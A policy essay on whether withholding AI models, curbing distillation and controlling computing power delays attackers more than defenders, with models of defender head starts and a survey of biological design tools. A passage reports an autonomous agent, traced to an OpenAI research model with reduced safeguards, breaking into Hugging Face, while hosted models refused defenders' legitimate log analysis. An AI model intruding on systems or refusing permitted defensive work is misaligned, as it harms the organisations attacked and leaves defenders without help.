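Withholding a model delays an independent follower very little, because the follower's progress does not depend on when the leader publishes. A follower that distils the leader's model has to wait until it can query that model. Suppose, with invented figures, that the leader finishes a model in January, and that a follower would need until October to match it alone but only four months by distilling it. If the leader offers the model to customers at once, the follower catches up in May. If the leader waits three months, until April, the follower catches up three months later, in August. If the leader waits until July,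 distillation would take until November, so the follower catches up sooner by working alone, in October. Withholding the model therefore delays this follower by at most five months, from May to October.

A ban on publishing weights does not cause this delay by itself, because followers can distil a hosted model. The American companies' complaints concern models that were available only as hosted models. To slow down a follower that distils, a government or company also has to block its access to the hosted model, including access through false accounts or an intermediary.

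It is unclear how much the Chinese developers depend on distillation. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) says that DeepSeek's researchers estimated their lag at three to six months and expected it to grow to nine if they lost all access to distillation. If they are right, a complete cut-off would add three to six months to their lag. But the newspaper does not name its source, and the nine-month figure is a forecast.

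Distillation may also transfer some capabilities less well than others. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests this as a possible explanation for Kimi K3's weak results on software attacks. This may be because a follower can copy only what the leader's public model will output. CAISI and AISI tested the American models with some safeguards switched off, but the public versions have them on and refuse many requests for help with such attacks. If the same holds in biology, a leader could lengthen the lag there by blocking dangerous answers, without withholding the whole model. Nobody has demonstrated this, and a follower that copied general scientific reasoning might still work out the dangerous part itself.

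### Controlling computing power

A government that cannot stop a foreign developer from publishing may still be able to restrict its access to computing power. The United States has restricted chip exports since 2022, and on 19 November 2026 it extended its controls to computing power that companies rent abroad. The new rule requires a licence when someone knows that advanced chips will go to a data centre anywhere in the world that supplies large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China or another listed country. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) counts 22 listed countries, including Russia, Iran and North Korea. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule can also cover chips already in place. If a data centre in Malaysia starts using its existing chips for a Chinese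 customer above the rule's threshold, its operator needs permission from the US Bureau of Industry and Security. The bureau also requires licences for certain exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that export law uses for chips. The News International equates this with about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Epoch estimates that Moonshot used about 5.8 × 10²⁴ calculations to train Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from January 2026. If each of 750 chips sustained 400 trillion calculations a second, the same training would take more than seven months. A developer with less computing power than the threshold could still post-train a model, but would find it difficult to train a new flagship. Biological design tools need far less computing power, so they could fall outside the rule altogether.

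The United States can attempt this alone because its export rules follow American chip technology into other countries. Most governments have no comparable power over foreign developers. Even the American position has a legal weakness. The bureau now maintains that its 2023 rule already covered providing computing capacity, but WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the bureau had previously advised that its regulations did not cover this, and had supported a bill to give it the missing authority.

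So far, companies have done most of the work to block distillation. OpenAI and Anthropic look for suspicious patterns of use and cut off the accounts involved. The News International reports that Anthropic intercepted nearly 200 million exchanges it linked to suspected distillation. That figure shows the scale of the effort but doesn't measure how much got through. Sequoia Capital expects enforcement to make distillation harder, slower and more expensive without stopping state-backed developers.

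### Have the controls delayed Chinese releases?

In late November 2026, several news organisations reported delays at Chinese developers. VOA, citing Reuters, wrote that Z.ai had expected to release GLM-5.5 that month but was behind schedule, and that one source thought the new rule could delay the model until early 2027 or later. A person who knows Moonshot's operations said that losing all overseas computing power could lengthen the gap between the company's major releases from about six months to over a year. The News International reported that Moonshot had also cancelled a $150 million deal to use Nvidia chips in an Indonesian data centre.

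These reports show that people close to the companies expected delays and that one important model was late, but they do not establish why. The rule took effect in the same month that Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, and Reuters reported the delay a week later, so the rule can explain little of it unless data centres had already begun turning Chinese customers away. The News International blames anti-distillation measures for the delay up to that point, and the rule only for a possible further delay. GLM-5.5 was also to have 3 trillion parameters (the numbers that make up a model's weights), four times as many as GLM-5.4, the interim model that Z.ai released in the same week. Such a large increase could easily cause delays for technical reasons.

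The pattern across companies does not yet fit the rule well either. Paul Triolo, a consultant at DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more than others on overseas data centres, while Z.ai and DeepSeek have been working with the Chinese chipmaker Huawei. If rented computing power were the main constraint, Moonshot and Alibaba should have the longest delays, but the clearest reported delay was at Z.ai. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects limits on distillation to act first, by slowing updates to existing models, which depend on post-training, and limits on computing power to affect the next flagships.

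The rule had not yet taken full effect. In guidance of 1 December, the bureau gave some operators with existing Chinese customers until 17 February 2027 to obtain permission to continue serving them, and said it would decide case by case. Moonshot's forecast therefore concerns a loss of access that had not yet happened. A fair test would compare the release dates and capabilities of the more and less dependent companies during 2027. It would also have to allow for any change in the speed of the American leaders, because if both sides slow down, Chinese models can arrive later without the lag growing.

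### Did earlier chip controls narrow the gap?

Some critics think that controls on inputs eventually shorten the lag. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (2026) that the gap had narrowed after three years of tightening chip controls because China had to build cheaper and more self-sufficient technology. Chinese models did become cheap. AISI calculated that, at the developers' advertised prices, a long run on one of its simulated networks cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, although DeepSeek's model did not get as far.

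The evidence for a narrowing gap is mixed. AISI's estimate of the lag on cyber tasks fell from 6–10 months to 4–7, while Epoch's estimate of the general lag rose slightly, from three months to four. Graylin and Rosenwasser also cite usage on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many different models. The share of Chinese open-weight models there rose from under 2% in late 2024 to roughly 61% of usage among the top models in 2026. But users may choose a model for its price, so this is weak evidence of how its capabilities compare with those of the leading models.

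Even if the gap had clearly narrowed, that would not show that the controls were the cause. Chinese developers had strong reasons to become more efficient anyway, and with unlimited chips they might have caught up completely. The earlier controls also left them able to rent chips in Malaysia that they could not buy in China. The experience of 2022 to 2026 therefore gives both supporters and critics of the new rule only weak evidence about what it will do.

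Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* argues that export controls may buy time but can no longer determine who leads in AI. This is a serious objection to a policy aimed at lasting American dominance. It matters less if a government wants a few more months to prepare for a dangerous capability and uses them to do so.

However, each use of restrictions to gain time may make further delays harder to achieve. Graylin and Rosenwasser note that when Washington allowed limited sales of Nvidia's H200 chip, Beijing discouraged Chinese developers from buying it, to direct demand towards domestic chips. Chan expects the performance gap to widen in the near term, but thinks the move to domestic hardware could later leave China's industry less exposed to foreign restrictions. Triolo calls 2027 a critical year for learning whether Huawei's systems can sustain long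 training runs at close to Western performance. If they can, the United States will have much less power to delay later models.

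## Does a restriction delay attackers more than defenders?

The lag figures describe when the public can first download a comparable model, but some people do not have to wait that long. An intelligence agency may steal the weights or distil the hosted version. A hospital, or a volunteer who maintains free software, usually has to wait until someone publishes a comparable model. A restriction can therefore give a capable attacker a head start over defenders.

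Commey's model of this problem has three groups. Sophisticated attackers have the money and skill to look for substitutes. Opportunistic attackers use whatever is easy to get. Dispersed defenders are the many organisations and individuals who could use the capability for protection.

### Who gets a substitute first?

As in Case 1, each group finds a substitute at a constant average rate, which is *s* for sophisticated attackers and *d* for defenders. Each rate covers every route open to the group, from theft to a foreign release. Commey's central values are *s* = 0.95 and *d* = 0.70 a year. The chance that a sophisticated attacker has a substitute after *t* years is 1 − exp(−*st*).

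| Group | Average wait under restriction | Has a substitute after one year | Added by releasing at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated attackers | 1.05 years | 61% | 39 points |
| Dispersed defenders | 1.43 years | 50% | 50 points |
| Opportunistic attackers | Very long | Near 0% | Nearly 100 points |

If the developer releases the model at once, everyone has it from the first day. Under a restriction, the group that finds substitutes at a higher rate has the capability for longer on average. Commey measures this in discounted years, which give less weight to later access. With a discount rate *r*, a group that finds substitutes at rate *x* gets an average of *x* / (*r*(*x* + *r*)) discounted years of access. This rises with *x*, so the restriction gives attackers more access than defenders exactly when their rate, *s*, is greater than the defenders' rate, *d*. At the central values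 and a discount rate of 0.35, attackers get 2.09 discounted years on average and defenders get 1.90. Defenders would still get access first about 42% of the time.

Restriction may still be the better policy, because it takes time away from both groups. Each would have had 2.86 discounted years with immediate release, so the attackers lose 0.77 and the defenders 0.95. The better choice depends on how much harm the attackers would have done in their lost time and how much the defenders would have prevented in theirs. In one of Commey's examples, attackers find substitutes four times as fast as defenders, but the model is five times as useful to attackers as to defenders. Release then adds slightly more to the attackers' expected capability after a year than to the defenders'.

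Opportunistic attackers can also determine whether release does more harm than good. In an invented example, defenders with full access prevent 10 units of harm, sophisticated attackers with full access cause 10 and opportunistic attackers with full access cause 2. On the table's one-year figures, release prevents an extra 5 units of harm but lets sophisticated attackers cause an extra 3.9 and opportunistic attackers an extra 2. Release is therefore worse than restriction by 0.9 units, even though the restriction holds back defenders more than sophisticated attackers. Without the opportunistic attackers, release would be better by 1.1 units.

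The case for releasing a model is stronger when the attacker a government fears most already has a substitute. Withholding the model then deprives defenders without hindering that attacker. Commey concludes that control is justified in this situation only if the opportunistic misuse and irreversible losses it avoids outweigh the lost defensive benefits.

A ban on using foreign models at home is especially likely to favour attackers, because law-abiding companies and laboratories comply, which lowers *d* but leaves *s* unchanged.

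Refusals by commercial hosted AI models hindered defenders in an incident in July 2026. After an autonomous agent broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, the models refused to help its staff analyse more than 17,000 recorded events because the records contained real attack commands. The staff finished the analysis with the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 on their own servers. OpenAI later identified the main driver of the attack as one of its own research models, which it had been testing with reduced safeguards, so the attacking side had faced fewer refusals than the defending side.

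The refusals came from companies' safeguards rather than a national restriction, but a government that required such safeguards everywhere could cause the same problem. Commey cautions that nobody ran a controlled comparison and that the incident does not show public weights would have prevented the break-in. Hugging Face recommended keeping the safeguards on hosted models and having a vetted model ready on one's own servers for emergencies.

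### Giving defenders a head start

Commey calls a period of early access for selected defenders, followed by public release, a defender-first window. If defenders deploy protection at rate *m* and the window lasts *t* years, the chance that they finish before attackers find a substitute and before the window closes is:

P = *m*/(*m* + *s*) × (1 − exp(−(*m* + *s*)*t*))

The first factor is the chance that the defender would finish before the attacker if there were no deadline. The second is the chance that at least one of them finishes before the deadline.

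Commey's central values are *m* = 2.5 and *s* = 0.95, where this value of *m* means that deployment takes just under five months on average. With a one-year window, the first factor is 0.72 and the second is 0.97, so P is about 70%. That may be too high even for cyber security, where open-weight models have recently been four to seven months behind. If attackers find a substitute that quickly on average, P falls to between 45% and 58%.

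The chance is far lower for a slow biological countermeasure. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the countermeasure takes five years on average (*m* = 0.2) and attackers need four months (*s* = 3). With a one-year window, P is 0.0625 × 0.96, or about 6%. Keeping the window open forever would raise P only to 6.25%. If attackers took twice as long, P for the one-year window would be about 10%. If defenders had instead done most of the work beforehand and needed only one more year on average, it would be about 25%.

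Even 6% is too high for a vaccine. A constant rate implies some chance of finishing in the first few weeks, but a vaccine must go through trials and then manufacture. If those steps take more than a year, the chance of finishing within a one-year window is zero. Commey acknowledges that sequential tasks generally do not fit the formula.

Other biological defences are more like software. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) proposes AI-assisted pathogen surveillance, automated screening of people who want access to biological tools, and privileged access to leading models. A company that runs a screening system could update it quickly, as Mozilla did with Firefox, so a window almost useless for vaccines might still be worthwhile for screening.

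OpenAI has started a programme along these lines, announced in *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*, to give vetted partners who are building biodefence tools access to advanced models. Equipping defenders through trusted access is also the first of five parts of its wider plan, *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age*.

*The Oracle's Gambit* offers another argument for giving defenders a period of early access. In its model, defenders benefit from being more capable than attackers and gain nothing from an advance that both sides receive together. Only early access gives defenders a lead, because immediate publication gives the new AI model to both sides and a permanent embargo withholds it from both. Commey's model adds the possibility that attackers find a substitute during the early-access period, which would end the lead early.

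Early access also doesn't help defenders who are left out, and those who get it may be slow to use it. Bengio and colleagues observe that AI tools are difficult to adopt in critical sectors because they lack standard quality checks, a constraint attackers don't face. Commey therefore recommends tying public release to milestones, such as tested patches, instead of a date. The formula also leaves out the risk of leaks. Each additional recipient extends the protection but adds another place from which the weights or the access could leak.

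### Comparing four policies

Commey also ran a simulation to see which of four policies does best under different assumptions. Two of the policies are a defender-first window and controlled access, meaning hosted or otherwise gated use. The other two publish the weights immediately, either with default safeguards or with minimal restrictions. Each policy's score is its benefits minus its expected harm and any irreversible loss. Commey varied thirteen inputs within set ranges, giving 2,048 combinations, and then repeated the simulation with narrower and wider ranges.

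| Policy | Share of combinations won, reference ranges | Share won, wide ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights with safeguards | 43.6% | 33.4% |
| Defender-first window | 31.3% | 23.7% |
| Controlled access | 18.3% | 32.3% |
| Open weights with minimal restrictions | 6.8% | 10.6% |

The percentages are shares of the combinations of assumptions tested, not probabilities that a policy is best. They also depend heavily on the ranges chosen for those assumptions. Controlled access was best in 7.7% of combinations with the narrow ranges and 32.3% with the wide ones, so someone who favoured or opposed it could get a figure that supported their view by choosing different ranges.

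In this model, the case for restriction depends more on the amount of opportunistic misuse than on how quickly sophisticated attackers get around the restriction. Controlled access came out best in 2.5% of combinations when opportunistic misuse was in the lowest quarter of its range, and in 38.2% when it was in the highest. As sophisticated attackers' speed of substitution went from the slowest quarter of its range to the fastest, that share fell from 25.3% to 12.9%. The everyday benefits of wide access also matter a great deal. When they were largest, controlled access came out best in only 6.5% of combinations.

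At the central values, a window of 1.72 years did slightly better than immediate release with safeguards. Commey warns against reading this as a recommendation, because 1.72 years is close to the two-year maximum the simulation allowed. Of the 642 combinations in which the window did better, 118 were near ties.

The inputs that determine these results are all assumed, because nobody has measured how long sophisticated attackers or dispersed defenders take to find substitutes, or how many attackers a public release would enable. The assumption of independence is a problem here too, because a foreign open-weight release reaches attackers and defenders on the same day. Sophisticated attackers are then ahead only from the time they steal or distil the restricted model until that release, unless the law or a lack of computing power stops defenders from using the released model.

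The results are harder still to apply to biology. Commey takes the practical evidence mainly from cyber security and says that effects in other fields remain an open question. At the central values, the everyday benefits of safeguarded release exceed those of controlled access by 0.74 units over all future years, while the one-time loss from weights that nobody can recall is 0.38. Even in the wide version, that loss never exceeds 0.9. An AI model that substantially raised the chance of a pandemic could cause a loss well outside this range. The discount rate also makes harm five years away count for only about a sixth as much as harm today, which is questionable when defences take years to build.

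Default safeguards, the policy that most often performed best, may not be available for biological design tools. These safeguards depend largely on a model refusing harmful requests, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* points out that biological design tools cannot assess a user's intent or refuse a request.

### The dispute over biology

The offence-defence balance is the relative cost of attacking and of defending against the attack. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, thinks it may strongly favour attackers in biology. In a July 2026 post for Anthropic, he worries that capable models could help people quickly turn viruses into pandemic weapons using widely available materials, while defence would take years even in a best case such as Operation Warp Speed, the US programme to speed up Covid-19 vaccines. In terms of the window formula, he expects *m* to be very small.

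Amodei was responding to Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter that more than 270 companies and organisations had signed by early August. The signatories argue that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use, and that open models let many teams find and fix vulnerabilities. They add that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. Amodei replies that wide access is at least as likely to favour attackers as defenders, and that rigorous testing before release should settle the question.

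The letter's examples of defence come from cyber security, not biology. *Asymmetries in Biosecurity* summarises a 2025 report by the research organisation RAND, which found five broad asymmetries between attack and defence in biology, four of which favour attackers. One of these four is speed, since a released pathogen multiplies by itself, while researchers must discover, test and manufacture a vaccine.

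Fast vaccine design is a reason for more optimism about defence. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* (2026) notes that scientists can design the code for an mRNA vaccine within hours of learning a pathogen's genetic sequence. But the vaccine must still be tested, manufactured and distributed, and after an attack with a new pathogen, work on a vaccine may not begin until people have fallen ill.

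The balance between attackers and defenders also differs from one conflict to another, as The Course Correct's *You don't understand the offense-defense balance, pt 1* argues. In one of its invented examples, a country that fortifies its borders against invasion makes it safer for a hostile neighbour to use a contagious pathogen, because infected people are less likely to carry it back. The essay still supports some defensive technology, but objects to assuming that a technology that helps in one conflict will help in all of them. A government deciding whether to restrict a model therefore has to ask which attackers the model would help and which countermeasures would stop them.

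Amodei wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, and says the testing would have to be global to be effective. He does not conclude that governments should ban open-weight models. He calls those without dangerous capabilities a public good, and thinks that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing about misuse. His argument about biology therefore supports holding back particular models if tests find them dangerous.

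Both sides have money at stake. Critics accuse Anthropic of disparaging open models to protect its business from cheaper competition, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance*. Many of the letter's signatories sell chips, cloud services or software to people who use open models. Commey notes that a company can profit from controlled access whether or not it improves security, so a developer's preference is a poor guide to the public interest.

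### The Open-Weight Paradox

Gomes (2026) argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that restricting open models without offering a supervised alternative moves risk to places where nobody monitors it. In his account, some users turn to unauthorised tools, some become more dependent on foreign cloud companies, and others move to providers outside Western regulation.

Part of his concern is the concentration of power. Only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and 30 of those offer the processors that advanced AI needs. The United States has about three quarters of the world's computing performance in large AI clusters. A health ministry in a country without such facilities can download an open model and adapt it. Without open models, it may have to send its data to a foreign provider that can change or withdraw the service. This directly affects pandemic defence, because public-health laboratories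 in such countries are among the dispersed defenders.

Gomes's evidence that restrictions push people into hidden channels is less relevant to biology. He cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, and a survey in which 69% of 302 cybersecurity leaders suspected or knew that employees were using prohibited AI tools. These cases show that demand continues after a prohibition, but not what a would-be bioterrorist would do. Gomes makes no specific argument about biodefence.

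He also accepts that access limits can reduce real risks, especially from extreme capabilities or specific threats. But he argues that displacement and dependence may cancel the gain unless there are supervised alternatives, such as a monitored cloud service with subsidised access. A government could accept that argument and still restrict a dangerous biological model, provided legitimate laboratories abroad could use it under supervision.

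Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) reports a similar proposal for tiered access to the data behind biological models, so that legitimate scientists could still use the datasets with the most potential for misuse. Good vetting could keep *d* high while lowering *s*. But a national scheme open only to the country's residents would exclude most of the world's defenders.

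Gomes would prefer to leave weights open and put controls into the chips that run them. Under his proposal, chips would log large training runs, tie the most capable models to approved installations and check in periodically with a licensing authority. He acknowledges that older chips would remain outside the system for years. A threshold meant for large training runs could also miss many biological design tools, as the American rule on rented computing power may.

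### Attackers with few substitutes

Successful biological attacks are extremely rare. One reason, according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, is that people who want to carry out an attack seldom have the necessary expertise and resources. Amodei fears that AI will supply the missing expertise. How much AI helps novices in practice is disputed, but if it does help them, a national restriction can affect them more than other attackers.

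Suppose country A restricts a model in January, an intelligence agency steals the weights in February, and a developer abroad publishes a comparable model in August. The restriction delays the agency by one month. Someone who cannot steal or distil a model, and does not know anyone who can, has to wait seven months. Opportunistic attackers in Commey's model also lack alternatives, so immediate release adds almost the AI's full capability to what they could already do.

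Almost no amateur attackers can switch to another model until the foreign one is released. Even then, they may find it difficult to run the weights themselves. Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised processors for Kimi K3, far more than an amateur is likely to own. But a hosting company might run the model for a small fee, so any further delay depends partly on how carefully such companies check their customers.

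Default safeguards could discourage some opportunistic attackers after publication. Commey's central assumption is that they prevent 62% of opportunistic misuse, while sophisticated attackers remove them. This share may shrink over time, because one skilled person can post a copy without the safeguards for everyone else to use. Country A could delay opportunistic attackers beyond August only if the foreign developer held back as well. Against the intelligence agency, better security at the company in country A would achieve more.

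## How widely are biological design tools already available?

In the examples so far, the restricted model came from one of a few large companies. Biological design tools mostly come from universities, and their developers have often published enough for others to run or rebuild the tools. A government that wants to restrict these tools has to deal with many more developers, many of them abroad, and copies often already exist.

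### What the tools do

The largest group of biological design tools designs proteins, the chains of amino acids that carry out most functions in living cells. A researcher specifies a site on a target, such as a protein on the surface of a cancer cell, and the tool proposes a chain that should fold into a shape that binds there. Other tools design small drug molecules, suggest changes to a genome or model how the immune system will respond to a vaccine. Some predict a pathogen's properties from its genetic sequence, for example whether a drug will still work against it.

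Prediction tools show most clearly why the field is dual-use. A tool that estimates how readily a new virus spreads can guide vaccine development, but Carter and Butchello (2026) warn in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* that someone could misuse it to help design a more harmful variant.

A laboratory still has to make and test any molecule a tool designs, and AI designs often fail. But some ambitious designs have worked. *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers used generative models to design complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria, and then produced working phages. The experiment does not show that a tool could do the same for a virus that infects people.

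The tools are also hard to use, which gives some protection. A user typically has to choose the right tool, prepare its inputs, run it from a command line and interpret technical results. AI agents, language models that can operate other software by themselves, may take over part of this work. Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) found in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* that agents can handle the initial interactions with such tools, which could reduce the expertise a user needs. They call for further tests of what agents can design.

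### Many developers and low costs

Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* covers 1,196 models released since September 2024. Universities produced the vast majority. Most of the models came from the United States and China, a smaller share from Britain, Canada, Germany and Switzerland, and a handful each from many other countries. American organisations and large companies are more prominent among the developers of the 72 models that Epoch AI considers notable. Zakaria describes an earlier collection of 1,131 tools from 76 countries. With so many possible suppliers, most countries are in the position of country A in Case 1, where one restriction added only 18 days.

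Many projects also cross borders. Of the 865 models for which Epoch AI had developer information, 249 (29%) involved organisations from more than one country. If one country forbids a university to publish a tool, a co-author abroad may already have the code.

Training these tools is cheap compared with training language models. The few models with estimates took between 10¹⁷ and 10²⁴ calculations to train. Epoch AI compares the low end to a day's work for one graphics processor and puts the cost of the largest runs in the high millions of dollars. Leading language models need about a hundred times as much computing as the largest biological ones. The American rule on rented computing power would therefore do little to stop even the largest of these training runs. A developer could finish that run in about 39 days with 750 chips, each sustaining 400 trillion calculations a second.

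Regulators have tried to allow for this difference. A US executive order, since rescinded, set a lower computing threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences (Peppin et al., 2025). But a threshold low enough to cover the tools that need the least computing would also cover much ordinary university research. Halstead argues in *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* that these tools may pose greater risks than chatbots and will probably need their own policy.

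Biological design tools may be more widely available than the share with open weights suggests. About 23% of the models in Epoch AI's database have open weights, but 28% have public training code and 46% have public training data. Just 3.8% are available only as a hosted service. Carter and Butchello explain that a competent person with a model's code, its training data and enough computing power can produce a model of equal performance without the weights. For a small tool, the computing power costs very little.

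Scientists publish this much partly because most journals and many funders require it. Published models become starting points for new ones. About one in five models in the database is a fine-tuned version of an existing model, and 58 of them build on a single family of protein models called ESM-2. A government that restricted new tools would leave these earlier models in circulation.

### Few tools have safeguards

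Epoch AI found documented safeguards in 3.2% of the models in the database. Over half of the models with safeguards were leading language models. Of the leading language models, 95% had safeguards, compared with 1.4% of the other models, or about 17. Developers gave roughly 11 of these 17 extra training to make them safer, filtered dangerous sequences out of the training data for six, and screened requests or outputs for one.

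*Announcing expanded biology AI coverage* (Villalobos and Atanasov, 2025) reported a similar result from an earlier version of the survey, in which fewer than 3% of more than 360 biological models had any safeguards. The claim in policy discussions that only 3% of 375 tools have safeguards probably comes from the same dataset.

Many biological tools add little to the risk of an attack and may not need safeguards, so the 97% without reported safeguards are not necessarily all dangerous. The surveys may also have missed some safeguards. Epoch AI used language models to read most of the papers, and its staff checked by hand only the 72 notable models and the entries with reported safeguards. But some of the safeguards it counted are easy to remove.

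Developers are unlikely to close this gap by themselves. *AI and biosecurity* (2024) gives three reasons why voluntary risk assessment will not be enough: academics are under pressure to publish quickly, they often lack biosecurity expertise, and the field has no standard way to evaluate the risk.

### The Global Risk Index

A government needs to know how many tools are both easy to obtain and capable of contributing to serious harm. RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, tried to find out in their Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools, published in September 2025.

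Researchers found 890 tools by searching the scientific literature, then added 196 suggested by experts and 45 from a targeted search. They shortlisted 367 of these 1,131 tools that might be among the most capable, and chose 57 of those for full assessment, aiming for a variety of tasks, technical designs and potential misuses. The 57 tools came from 24 countries, and most were less than 18 months old.

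The assessors gave each tool a single score based on how far its capabilities could help someone cause harm and how mature and available it was. From these scores, they placed 13 tools in the Red category, for which they recommended action, and 15 in Amber. Amber tools warrant a case-by-case follow-up, according to RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*. The remaining 29 needed no immediate action.

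Eight of the 13 Red tools (61.5%) were fully open source. A ban on those eight now would come after anyone interested had been able to copy them. The other five were not fully open, so the governments of the countries where they were developed might still be able to limit access. That would help only if no open tool can do the same job. The index does not show whether one can, because its 57 tools were selected for variety, without a search for substitutes.

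The share of Red tools is a poor guide to the whole field. Applying the same 23% to all 1,131 tools would give about 260 Red ones, but that would be a serious overestimate if the shortlist picked out the most capable tools, as intended. The 310 shortlisted tools that the assessors did not score could also include dangerous ones. The 61.5% figure does not show that dangerous tools are more likely than others to be open, because availability counts towards the score. An open tool is therefore more likely to be rated Red than a closed one with the same capabilities.

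Outsiders cannot easily check the ratings. Manlangit, Hau Sorensen and colleagues point out in *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard* that the index does not disclose which tools it assessed or show which national rules apply to them. Secrecy is understandable in a list of the tools most open to misuse, but a government with only the public version cannot tell whether any of the Red tools were developed on its territory.

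A Red rating in the index is a judgement about what a tool could contribute to an attack, not evidence that anyone has used it in one or could carry one out with its help. Uplift trials give more direct evidence on whether a tool could help an attacker, because they compare people who have an AI model with people who do not. The index is better suited to deciding which tools to test first, and Zakaria recommends urgent evaluations of the priority tools.

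It is also a snapshot of a field that changes quickly. RAND is therefore developing the Risk Index Observatory, which will eventually search the web for new tools, screen them with a language model and pass the most concerning ones to experts. The public will see summaries, and trusted governments will get the details. A web search can find a tool only after someone has described or released it, which may be too late to withhold it. The project's planned risk calculator could help sooner, because developers can enter a tool's characteristics and their release plans before publishing it. But developers will be assessing their own work, and nothing obliges them to act on the result.

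### Giving access only to vetted researchers

A developer can keep the weights of a new tool private and let only approved people use it. Google DeepMind, for example, gives selected researchers access to AlphaProteo, which designs new proteins. Some companies apply similar limits to general-purpose models. Axios reports that Anthropic's Claude designed proteins that bind to 14 different targets, but that the company does not make protein design generally available in its most capable model.

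Carter and Butchello propose a system that sets access to each tool according to its risk. Its strictest level covers tools such as a model trained on the genomes of high-risk pathogens and validated with new experiments.

| Risk level of the tool | Who may have the full model | Who may use a hosted version |
|---|---|---|
| Very low | Anyone | Anyone |
| Low | Identified, legitimate users | Anyone |
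| Medium | Identified, legitimate users with a reason to use it | Identified, legitimate users |
| High | Identified, legitimate users with a specific project that requires it | Identified, legitimate users with a reason to use it |

Checks can be less demanding for a hosted tool than for a downloadable one because the host can monitor its use. For a low-risk tool, an institutional email address might be enough to download the full model. For the most dangerous tools, the host would also check the user's identity, publications and grant documents, and contact a colleague who knows about the project.

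These checks make some legitimate research harder. Scientists often need the full model to reproduce a result or improve on it. A small laboratory with high staff turnover may struggle to run a vetting system for years, and may have to pay for legal advice and computing. Tests of legitimacy also tend to favour people at wealthy, established institutions over those at newer or poorer ones, particularly in the Global South. Some of the experts whom Carter and Butchello interviewed said that foreign scientists might find it difficult to join a platform run by the US government. However, a well-run hosted version can widen access, because its users do not need powerful computers or much programming skill.

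Vetting users may become less effective as general models improve. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, warns that agents may become able to reproduce some functions of a restricted tool from published papers, public datasets and open software. If so, a tool built entirely from public material will be the hardest to keep from people who fail vetting.

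### Holding back data

Developers can publish a tool but leave the most sensitive data out of its training. The Arc Institute did this with Evo 2, a model with 40 billion parameters that can predict the effects of genetic changes and help design sequences as long as a genome. According to Epoch AI, its developers excluded certain viral and other pathogen-related sequences. Anyone can then use the model for other biology without vetting. Scientists who study the excluded pathogens, including those working on vaccines, presumably get a less useful model. The Frontier Model Forum considers such filtering only partly durable, because further training may restore some of what the developers left out.

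Unpublished data offer better protection. Epoch AI concludes that the availability and quality of data limit progress in biological AI more than computing power does. Carter and Butchello call data a key bottleneck, particularly for tools that deal with pathogens. They say a developer who trained a model on private data can control access to the model by controlling access to the data. One of their interviewees described biological tools as just a condensed form of their training data.

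The bottleneck is a reason to decide who may use a dataset before anyone generates it. The RAND strategy that proposed tiered data access covers this stage. Its lead author, Steph Guerra, told Axios that large projects should generate the data needed to cure diseases, with tiered access for the most sensitive datasets. She is more worried about open data from universities and research institutes than about pharmaceutical companies, which already keep much of their data private. Guerra also said that AI in biology had not yet crossed most of the dangerous thresholds. If she is right, much of the data that would matter most may still be unpublished.

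Biologists already work with some restricted data. GISAID, a database of influenza and coronavirus sequences, requires users to register with an institutional email address and accept its terms, and developers have still used it to train at least 38 of the models in Epoch AI's database. Human genome data usually has much stricter access rules. These systems show that scientists can work under such rules, but neither had to stop a determined attacker from getting a single dangerous dataset, so they don't show that the rules would be secure enough.

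### What one country can still withhold

A single country can do most by restricting a tool or dataset that is unpublished and hard for others to reproduce. Suppose a government pays for a large set of experiments on how changes to a virus affect its behaviour, and a laboratory abroad would need two years to repeat them. Keeping the data private would delay a comparable foreign tool by about two years if that laboratory starts when the first project finishes, or by about one year if it started a year earlier. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why a country with unusual data may achieve more in biology than the lags of a few months between language models suggest.

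A government can do very little about a protein design tool that a university released last year with its code, weights and training data. A ban would mainly affect law-abiding laboratories in that country, including those working on treatments.

Many biological design tools are only partly public. If a university has published a tool's code but not its weights, withholding the weights helps only if the training data are private or training is expensive. If the data are public and the tool is small, another laboratory may be able to retrain it in days.

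A government also has more influence over unpublished work than the number of foreign developers suggests, because it often funds that work. It can require a secure hosting plan as a condition of a research grant and cover the cost, as Carter and Butchello recommend. They also note that export controls can apply to databases that researchers share internationally but do not make public. The exemption for published information, which weakens American controls on open models, does not cover such data. Journals would have to cooperate by accepting papers whose full data and model are available to reviewers but not to readers.

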